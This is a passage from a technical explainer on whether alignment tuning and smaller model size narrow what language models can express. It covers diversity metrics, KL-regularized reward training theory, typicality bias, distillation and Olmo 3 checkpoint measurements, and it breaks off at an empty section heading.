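# Whether alignment tuning and smaller size narrow what language models can express

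## The two claims and what "expressive range" can mean

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment) in a text, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. "Expressive range" loosely means the breadth of voices, styles, opinions and characters a model can produce. Two common claims about it are that safety training flattens a model's personality and that smaller models lose breadth but gain focus.

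In its strongest form, the first claim is that safety training takes away a model's ability to write in more than one register. A model trained only on web text and books can continue a sermon, a ransom note or a teenager's diary, each in its own register. After safety training, on this view, the model responds to a request for any of these in the same polite assistant's voice, with only superficial changes. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), a paper on strengthening the effect of role instructions, describes a collapse towards a "generic, educated, accommodating assistant" that often persists even when the user plainly wants something else.

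The second claim is that smaller models can express less because they have less capacity. A small model has fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so its developer has to choose which abilities to prioritise. If the developer chooses code and arithmetic, the model will probably lose rare dialects and unpopular opinions. Anthropic's advice to customers, *Claude models explained*, supports the idea that smaller models have less breadth, but not that they are more specialised. Anthropic writes that its larger models "tend to have more wisdom, creativity, and writing skills" than smaller ones with similar benchmark scores, but denies that any of its model classes specialises in one type of work. It gives no measurements for either statement.

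### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Alignment tuning is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into a helpful and safe assistant.

Most companies keep the details of training to themselves, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). It also released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. The base model with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, then went through three steps of alignment tuning.

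The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 Think used about 2.27 million examples, and other models had generated the reasoning and answers in most of them.

Next came preference tuning, which uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a score, and the language model is trained to score highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective directly on the pairs, without the separate scoring model. Olmo 3 Think was trained with DPO on 200,000 pairs. The preferred answer in each pair came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so no person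 ranked them.

The last step was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The model writes an answer, a checking program or a judge model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Safety training aims to make a model refuse or avoid harmful output, and it is a small part of Olmo 3 Think's post-training. The three safety collections in the SFT data contain 89,642 examples, about 4% of the total, and those in the preference data contain 11,881 pairs, about 6%. None of the four domains in the reinforcement learning stage is safety. A small share of the data can still have a large effect, so these percentages don't rule out safety training as a cause of lost variety. But a drop in variety between Olmo's base model and its finished assistant is not evidence that safety training in particular caused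 it, since most of the training in between was on mathematics, code and following instructions.

Alignment tuning can also target personality directly. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a training stage that Anthropic added with its Claude 3 models to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Anthropic wrote a list of traits and had the model generate user messages relevant to each one. The model then wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to train Claude further. Since this form of preference tuning aims to produce a richer character, alignment tuning does not flatten personality by definition, and whether it tends to do so in practice is an empirical question.

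### Tiers and distillation

Companies usually sell models as a family of tiers that differ in size, speed and price. Anthropic's tiers run from Haiku, the cheapest and fastest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable and Mythos, which are two packages of the same underlying model. Tiers are commercial categories and can differ in much more than parameter count.

One common difference is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. In the form that *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) defines, a "student" learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. A looser form trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, as the SFT stage of Olmo 3 did. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba put the flagship models in its Qwen3 family through four stages of tuning but trained the lightweight ones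 on the outputs of larger models, which took a tenth of the computing time. If a small Qwen3 model has a narrow voice, the cause may be its size, or it may have learned the narrowness from its teacher.

### Three properties under one name

Someone who says a model has lost its range could be referring to any of three properties. Sample variety is how much the model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Steerable range is how many distinct styles, views and characters the model can produce convincingly on request. Default character is the traits and voice the model shows when nobody has asked it to play a role.

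A model can have a wide expressive range in one sense and a narrow range in another. For example, a model might answer every general request for a poem with nearly the same sonnet about rain, but write a good drinking song or Victorian hymn when the user asks for one. It would have almost no sample variety but a wide steerable range. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes the same distinction for opinions. It uses "default collapse" to mean that answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and "steerability loss" to mean that explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. The paper notes that neither implies the other, since a model may favour one side by default and remain fully steerable.

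Conversely, a base model may give ten unrelated continuations of the same prompt without following an instruction in any of them. As an extreme case, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) note in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that a model with random parameters could score very high on vocabulary variety while producing nothing useful.

Steering often fails only partially. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of models' default personas, Google's Gemma 2 27B was told to act as a judge and then asked who it was. It adopted the role but kept its identity as an AI assistant, replying that it was "Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate the role of a judge". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly separates traits that appear by default from those that appear only under steering and those that resist it. For one of the two models it compares, seven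 general personality traits appeared by default, seven appeared only under steering, and four resisted it.

Default character is the property closest to what people ordinarily mean by personality, and a strong, consistent character can lower sample variety. In *Lecture 13* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows several versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each tuned further towards a different character, answering a question about where to buy steroids. The original declines in a single flat sentence, the sarcastic version jokes about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talks of rivers carving stone. Lambert describes all the replies as refusals. If the poetic version answered a hundred times, the answers would probably share their cadence and imagery and so score low on sample variety, though readers wouldn't call the voice flat. Novelists with an unmistakable style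 would score low for the same reason. Low sample variety is therefore weak evidence of a dull character.

Users' complaints should also be read carefully. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some users protested that it was "the only model that still feels human", in a plea that Lambert quotes. GPT-4o had been through alignment tuning, including an update based on users' thumbs-up ratings, so these users were comparing one tuned model's character with another's, which doesn't show what tuning does to a base model.

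*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two aspects of sample variety: coverage, which is how much of the space of valid answers a model reaches, and distributional alignment, which is whether those answers appear in the right proportions. Coverage matters to a writer who wants plot ideas, while a researcher simulating a survey in which 60% of people said yes needs the right proportions and would regard extra variety as an error.

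### Measuring sample variety

Any measurement of sample variety depends on the temperature, T, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. In effect, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a single choice determines a metaphor for time, with "river" at 70% and "thief" at 30%. With the same model, the split becomes about 80 to 20 at T = 0.6 and about 60 to 40 at T = 2.

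Suppose we collect ten answers, seven that use the "river" metaphor and three that use "thief", and we count answers with the same metaphor as identical and answers with different metaphors as completely different. Researchers commonly measure the variety in such a set in three ways.

The simplest is to count clusters, meaning groups of answers that amount to the same thing. Here there are 2. It is hard to decide which answers amount to the same thing. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names form one cluster. They trained a classifier to judge this, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

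Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Of these, 7 × 3 = 21 contain one river and one thief and have distance 1. The other 24 have distance 0, so the mean is 21/45, or 0.47.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers. The idea comes from ecology, where ten species count as little more than one if a single species makes up nearly the whole population. The calculation starts from a table of the similarities between answers, divides every entry by the number of answers, and finds the table's eigenvalues. For ten answers, of which seven are identical and the other three are identical to each other but wholly unlike the seven, the eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.3 and eight zeros. Their Shannon entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61, and the score is e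 to that power, about 1.84. Ten identical answers would score 1, and ten wholly unlike ones would score 10.

The measures can disagree about which set is more varied:

| Ten answers | Clusters | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 river, 3 thief | 2 | 0.47 | 1.84 |
| 5 river, 5 thief | 2 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 7 river, 1 thief, 1 weaver, 1 glacier | 4 | 0.53 | 2.56 |

Mean distance ranks the even split between two metaphors above the set that contains four. The underlying weakness, which Friedman and Dieng identify, is that mean distance becomes less sensitive as the number of kinds grows. In a large sample, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 as the number of equally common kinds goes from two to four to eight, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

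The metaphor example resembles a real experiment. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), an influential paper on how similar models' answers are, asked many models for a metaphor involving time and reported two clusters, river and weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 750 answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a pickpocket in 16.4%. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, almost the same as in the invented example, though these answers were pooled from many models. The concentration is real, but the count of two clusters held up much less well. Across twelve topics, one clustering method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17 and a third 4 to 23.

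Schaeffer and colleagues also show that raw similarity scores need a baseline. Programs usually measure similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, because they shared a topic and a format. If the similarity between river and thief is set to 0.7 instead of 0, the mean distance of the same ten answers falls from 0.47 to 0.14, and their Vendi score falls from 1.84 to 1.45.

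Whether expressive range appears to grow or shrink can also depend on whether a measure is based on wording or meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories from Olmo 3's base model with stories from the finished Think version. Variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean pairwise distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

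### What a fair test must hold fixed

A test of the tuning claim has to compare a base model with models trained from it. Karouzos and colleagues do this with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, drawing 16 answers per prompt from each at temperature 0.6. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, but running each model at its recommended setting would have mixed the effect of tuning with the effect of the sampler. On tasks with checkable answers, they also measure the distance between answers twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. The second measurement is a form of effective diversity, which counts variety only among answers that meet a quality standard. This prevents a base model from scoring higher just because its wrong answers vary.

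Prompt format can also affect the result, since base models are trained on plain text and assistants are tuned on conversations. Sorensen and colleagues tried each tuned model with the plain format and two chat formats and kept whichever worked best. It is also less clear now what counts as a "base" model. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, so the model may have some of the assistant's behaviors before tuning starts, and a before-and-after comparison would miss them.

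Showing that safety training specifically reduces variety requires a stricter experiment that runs the same tuning with and without the safety examples. Ettinger and colleagues trained such a pair while choosing their data mix, but the nine benchmarks they report for it measure ability rather than variety.

To test the size claim, the models compared should share their training data and tuning recipe and differ only in the number of parameters. Popular model families often don't meet this condition. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by cutting down a larger model and then distilling, and Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on a larger teacher's predictions. These differences may not matter. The same study compared Llama 3.2 1B with TinyLlama, a model of similar size and design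 that had no teacher, and found no trace of distillation in how well the models' internal states separate true statements from false ones. But that property is very different from voice or style. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 are closer to a fair comparison. Their first stage of training used the same mix of text, with 5.9 and 5.5 trillion tokens respectively, and their SFT sets contain 2.27 and 2.25 million examples from the same sources.

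## Theory: why tuning or small size might narrow output

RLHF balances scoring highly against staying close to the starting model. This tradeoff has an exact solution, so we can calculate how varied a perfectly trained model's answers would be.

### The optimum of reward training

Take a single prompt. Let b(y) be the probability of answer y before reward training, p(y) its probability afterwards and R(y) its reward. Researchers usually call b the base or reference distribution, although in practice it often comes from a model that has already been through SFT. The goal is the p that maximises

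average of R(y) under p − β × KL(p‖b)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖b), is the average of ln(p(y)/b(y)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a short derivation of the best p. Define a new distribution

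G(y) = b(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln G(y) − β ln b(y) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for R(y) in the objective, the terms in b cancel and leave

β ln Z − β × KL(p‖G)

Z doesn't depend on p, so the objective is highest when KL(p‖G) is zero, which happens when p equals G. The tuned probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its base probability times exp(R/β). DPO has the same optimum, since it optimizes the same objective.

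For any two answers, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = b(y₁)/b(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

The model in the earlier example compares time to a river in 70% of its outputs and to a thief in 30%. If both metaphors receive the same reward, the split stays the same for every value of β. If β is 0.05, a reward 0.1 higher for the river multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, and raises its share to about 95%. The same advantage for the thief raises its share from 30% to 76%. If the thief's advantage is only 0.042, the split becomes even, and the tuned model's output is more varied than the base model's. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point for a target with two peaks, where a reward that favours whatever the starting model underweights can reproduce the target exactly.

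Under this formula, reward training does not necessarily narrow a model's answers. The effect depends on whether the reward favours answers that were already common, and on how large the differences in reward are compared with β.

Variety can also fall because bad answers disappear. Suppose 40% of the base model's answers contain no metaphor, 42% use the river and 18% the thief, and the reward is 1 for any metaphor and 0 for none. With β = 0.05, tuning divides the odds of a failure by e²⁰, almost half a billion, which leaves the river at 70% and the thief at 30%. A measure that includes failures will probably show a loss of variety, but the ratio between the two good answers hasn't changed, so the effective diversity hasn't either.

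The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it is mainly a theory of sample variety. Even if raters prefer river poems when the prompt is "write a poem about time", the optimal model can still write a thief poem when asked for one. Steerable range shrinks at the optimum only if the reward penalises a style even when someone requests it, as it might if raters marked down a rude character for being rude. Safety training fits the same formula by lowering the reward for harmful answers. It would remove a harmless ransom note from a crime story only if the reward treated that note as harmful too. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one request may also change the responses to others, which the formula leaves out.

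### Typicality bias

The calculation takes the reward as given. In RLHF the reward comes from human judgments, and people may prefer text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply because they have met them before. (The title refers to a prompting method that the paper proposes as a remedy.)

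They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its base probability:

R(y) = U(y) + α ln b(y)

The base probability stands in for familiarity, because a base model learns to give high probability to the kinds of text that people often write. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

G(y) ∝ b(y) × exp(U(y)/β) × exp((α/β) ln b(y)) = b(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(U(y)/β)

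If α is positive, the exponent on the base probability is greater than one. Suppose three equally useful answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The exponent is then 3, and the cubed probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most likely answer has risen from 0.5 to 0.78, even though raters had no preference on substance. This matters most in creative writing, where many answers may be about equally good and familiarity can decide which one raters prefer.

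An exponent of 3 resembles sampling at a temperature of one third, but a user can't simply undo it by raising the temperature, because temperature changes the probabilities of individual tokens and the exponent changes the probabilities of whole answers.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from the base version of GLM 4.5.

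This is good evidence that α is positive, but weaker evidence of how much narrowing to expect. Part of α may reflect real quality, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and a base model may also assign clearer prose a higher probability. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, averaging makes the bias term 200 times smaller. If we accept the reward scale as given, α = 0.57 then produces a mild sharpening at β = 0.05 (an exponent of about 1.06) and a severe one at β = 0.001 (3.85).

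Better reward models wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, and that the problem persists with more preference data. However, the theory assumes that people judged the answers. In the DPO data for Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer was simply the one from a larger model, so human taste could have entered only indirectly, for example through that model's training.

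### Is reward training designed to collapse?

"Mode collapse" is the usual term for a model concentrating on one or a few of the answers it could give. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings the optimum of training is narrow, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power would produce collapse. Many researchers instead treat collapse as a flaw in how training runs in practice.

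Their argument covers two situations. In the first, good answers earn slightly different rewards and the penalty is weak. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, so the lower-scoring answer will in practice never appear. In the second, all correct answers earn the same reward, as is usual in mathematics, but some were much rarer than others in the base model. The rare ones stay rare relative to the common ones, and weakening the penalty doesn't help.

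I'd put very different weight on these as explanations of lost variety.

Training with unequal rewards and a weak penalty removes good answers that the base model would have given. If the rewards are equal, training doesn't further narrow the range of correct answers and only preserves the base model's imbalance among them. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its mathematics justifies, because the optimum can also be varied if the base model is varied and the rewards are close together.

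*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if every answer has a nonzero probability at the start, every answer still has one at the optimum. Both results follow from the same formula. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never appear, so the proof doesn't guarantee varied stories in practice.

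*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow output to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. Without this penalty, a mixture of answers can never have a higher average reward than its best member, so any difference in reward favours giving the best answer every time. If several answers tie for best, every mixture of them earns the same average reward, so maximising reward does not determine how varied the model will be. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty. They measured a small rise in variety of meaning at that stage, which the formula above can neither predict nor rule out.

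GX-Chen and colleagues also assume in their argument that training reaches the optimum, but one of their experiments suggests that it may not. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which the base model already favoured. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s would be the same as in the base model, so the optimum can't explain a run that ended with only 2s. Chance probably played a part. If early batches happen to contain more correct 2s, training makes 2s more likely, and later batches then contain even more of them.

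### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, KL(model‖target), averages over the model's answers, so it is large when the model gives answers that are very unlikely under the target. Forward KL, KL(target‖model), averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model gives almost no probability to answers that the target produces.

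Suppose we place stories on a line from solemn to comic. The target distribution has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so almost no stories lie in the middle. A model that can represent only a single bell curve can either cover both peaks with a broad curve centred on 0, or fit one peak and leave out the other.

| Model's curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
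|---|---|---|
| Broad, centred on 0 (standard deviation 3.16) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, on one peak (standard deviation 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL favours the broad curve. The model then covers both comic and solemn stories, but its most common output is a muddled story between the two, which is about 28 times as common as in the target. Reverse KL favours the narrow curve, so the model writes good stories in only one style, either comic or solemn.

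Different stages of tuning use different directions of KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimises forward KL to the distribution of example answers, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to its optimum, the distribution G above. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety after reinforcement learning to this use of reverse KL, which concentrates the model on some high-probability regions of the target and neglects others.

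GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the table describes a model too simple to fit the target. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks can bring either divergence to zero, so both directions lead to the same two-peaked distribution. They think researchers should ask what the target looks like. They also show that replacing the penalty with forward KL doesn't guarantee variety, because it produces a different target in which equally rewarded answers still have the same relative probabilities as in the base model.

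The two accounts differ mainly over how close real training comes to its target. A large language model can certainly represent both solemn and comic stories. But reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, so if the model has stopped writing solemn stories, there are none to reward. The experiment with 1s and 2s fits this concern, so the shape of the target is probably only part of the explanation.

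Reverse KL can also help preserve the range of what a model can write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that reinforcement learning can move one part of a model's distribution towards high reward without disturbing the rest, whereas SFT may pull probability away from older behaviour to cover the new examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* studies this question with a similar two-peaked example. A training stage that makes responses to ordinary requests less varied could therefore still leave the model able to write in its older styles when asked.

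SFT trains a model to cover its examples, so its effect on variety depends on how varied those examples are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found no inherent bias towards collapse. Some models were more varied than their target, and fine-tuning could raise or lower variety towards the target. The SFT answers for Olmo 3 Think came from two teacher models. Even perfect SFT on those answers would reproduce the range of the two teachers, which may be much narrower than that of the web text the base model was trained on.

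### What smaller size could change

The simplest argument that small models lose range is that rare styles contribute little to the training loss. Base training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of real text, which is equivalent to minimising forward KL. If a dialect accounts for one token in 10,000, and poor predictions add 1 to the loss on each of those tokens, the overall loss rises by only 0.0001. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss more by using its parameters to predict common text slightly better. This would reduce its steerable range, because it could no longer write the dialect convincingly on request.

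The same limit can increase sample variety. Suppose that poems for sailors compare time to a river 90% of the time and to a thief 10% of the time, that poems for judges reverse these proportions, and that the training data contains equal numbers of each. A large model learns the connection between audience and metaphor and gives a 90 to 10 split for either audience, an effective number of 1.38 metaphors per prompt. A small model that can't learn the connection minimises its loss by giving a 50 to 50 split for both, an effective number of 2. Its samples are more varied, but asking for a poem for sailors doesn't change how often it uses each metaphor. The large model has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.69, because its answers are less spread out.

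These examples exaggerate the limits of small models. Even a model with one billion parameters can distinguish a sailor's style from a judge's. Capacity is more likely to matter when a model has to learn thousands of rare styles than when it has to learn two common ones.

Reward training could leave small models with narrower or broader output than larger ones. If a small model can't represent every peak of its target distribution, reverse KL favours dropping some of them. But a larger model may get closer to the optimum, which would make its output narrower than the small model's if the optimum is very narrow.

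Distillation adds another complication, because the student's range depends on its teachers and on the direction of KL. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) works out what happens when a model learns from several teachers at once, in a setting where the teachers are versions of the model conditioned on its own solutions. With forward KL, the best student gives each token the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities. With reverse KL, it gives the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, which is high only for tokens that every teacher finds plausible. Two invented teachers show how much this can matter:

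| | River | Thief | Glacier | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.10 |
| Teacher B | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 2.10 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.83 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.97 |

The forward-KL student is more varied than either teacher, and the reverse-KL student is less varied than both. Neither result depends on the student's size. If the teachers agree closely, or if there is only one, the ordinary average adds little or no variety.

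Many student models are trained only on the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so they can also miss rare answers by chance. If a teacher uses a style once in 1,000 answers and the student trains on 500 answers, there is a 61% chance that the training data doesn't include that style. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated training on model-written text made the rare parts of the distribution gradually disappear. A larger sample or a more varied set of teachers would reduce this loss without making the student larger.

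## Models compared before and after tuning

Tuning could in theory either narrow or broaden a model's answers, so its effect has to be measured. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared models after SFT with models that had also been through RLHF. RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts. Because the comparison started after SFT, it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Newer studies start from the base model and measure the effect of each stage.

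### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account. They compare the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with twelve models trained from it. Three are from successive stages of training Think, and three are from stages of training Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from base training to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

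The researchers used 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, covering summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt, they deleted any written-out reasoning and measured the average distance in meaning between pairs of its 16 final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

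| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both lose about two thirds of the base model's variety, but at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss happens at SFT, where its example answers came from only two teacher models. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT, and it loses much more variety at DPO than Think does. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because SFT had left little variety to remove.

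The figure of −38 for Instruct is its change from the base model. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, and it raised the variety of answers from 38% of the base level to 62%. This increase fits the theory that SFT moves a model towards the range of its examples. It doesn't prove that the number of teachers was responsible, because the Instruct data also dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software tools.

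Some reversals between stages also don't show up in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's DPO stage restored 21% of the base model's variety, and its reinforcement learning stage then removed 37%.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless and that the earlier stages cause the loss, because most of the RL-Zero models gained little ability. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, the six RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved about 93%. Training that barely changes what a model can do will probably also leave the variety of its answers nearly unchanged.

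One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did improve greatly, going from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. Its programs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct programs were less varied (0.07 against 0.12). The 0.12 is a rough estimate because the base model solved so few problems. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 93% as typical of successful reinforcement learning.

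Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was reducing the variety of Think's answers. They inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model had to answer at once, and concluded that this didn't recover variety on any task. Their detailed results support this for mathematics and most open-ended prompts, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where variety rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred them to a reference summary 13% of the time, down from 38%. Much of the recovered variety therefore probably consisted of poor summaries.

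### Fewer kinds of story

The base model's output varied most in creative writing. Its 16 stories from the same premise had a Vendi score of 6.9, meaning they were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. Both finished assistants scored about 2.6. Most of the drop came at SFT, after which Think scored 2.9 and Instruct 3.2. The RL-Zero models stayed between 6.7 and 7.0.

GPT-4.1 mini, which judged the stories' quality, also preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's, in 97.3% of comparisons each. It preferred the RL-Zero stories about half the time.

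The variety of word sequences rose sharply in the same stories, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as varied phrasing of similar content. Part of the rise may be due to repetition in the base model's stories. The measure counts distinct word sequences across all 16 stories and adjusts for length, so a story that repeats itself lowers the score, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. When the researchers ran the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0, its score rose from 0.23 to 0.36, still far below Think's 0.80.

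The fall from 6.9 to 2.6 is also hard to interpret because stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't repeat the measurement on good stories alone. If nearly all the base model's stories are worse, some of its variety may come from texts that drift from the premise or aren't stories at all. Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference-tuned models have more diversity among high-quality outputs. But a judge model may give higher scores to polished, conventional prose and so undervalue the strange but interesting stories that tuning removed.

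Results on contested questions are similarly ambiguous. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, both assistants' answers had 78% less variety of meaning than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether sentences in the same position in two answers contradict each other. A score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers therefore still contradicted each other more than they agreed, even though they were much more alike in overall meaning. The researchers couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected different views or just inconsistency.

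### Removed errors and real narrowing

Six of the tasks have checkable answers, so the researchers could compare the distance between all answers with the distance between correct ones. They measured the distance between correct answers only on prompts that had at least two. If tuning only removed errors, that distance would stay the same.

On GSM8K, the overall distance fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in Instruct. The distance between correct answers fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. The ratio of the second drop to the first suggests that about 65% of the lost variety was real narrowing and the rest came from removing errors.

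The same calculation for the other tasks gives somewhat different results from those in the paper's text:

| Task | Real narrowing, as stated | Real narrowing, from Instruct's averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% | 91% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% | 10% |

The largest disagreement is over MBPP. A separate measure, which compares the structure of correct programs, supports the higher figure. On MBPP, this measure fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, but on HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. The HumanEval result is the least reliable of the six because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another.

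The method also averages over different prompts for each model, because a weak model gets two correct answers mainly on easy prompts, while a strong model also gets them on hard ones. Some of the apparent narrowing could come from this difference. Restricting the comparison to prompts that both models solve at least twice would remove it.

IFEval is the most relevant of these tasks to expressive range, because many of its prompts ask for a piece of writing that meets a condition such as a minimum length. Among answers that met the conditions, the effective number of distinct answers fell from 3.2 in the base model to between 2.1 and 2.3 in the assistants. Mathematics had less variety to lose, since the effective number for the base model's correct answers to GSM8K was only 1.7.

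Karouzos and colleagues also compared Think, with its reasoning switched off, to an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. Both scored about 49% on an algebra test, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think. Differences in accuracy can't explain this gap in variety, but Think wasn't trained to work with its reasoning switched off.

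### Counting the choices at each token

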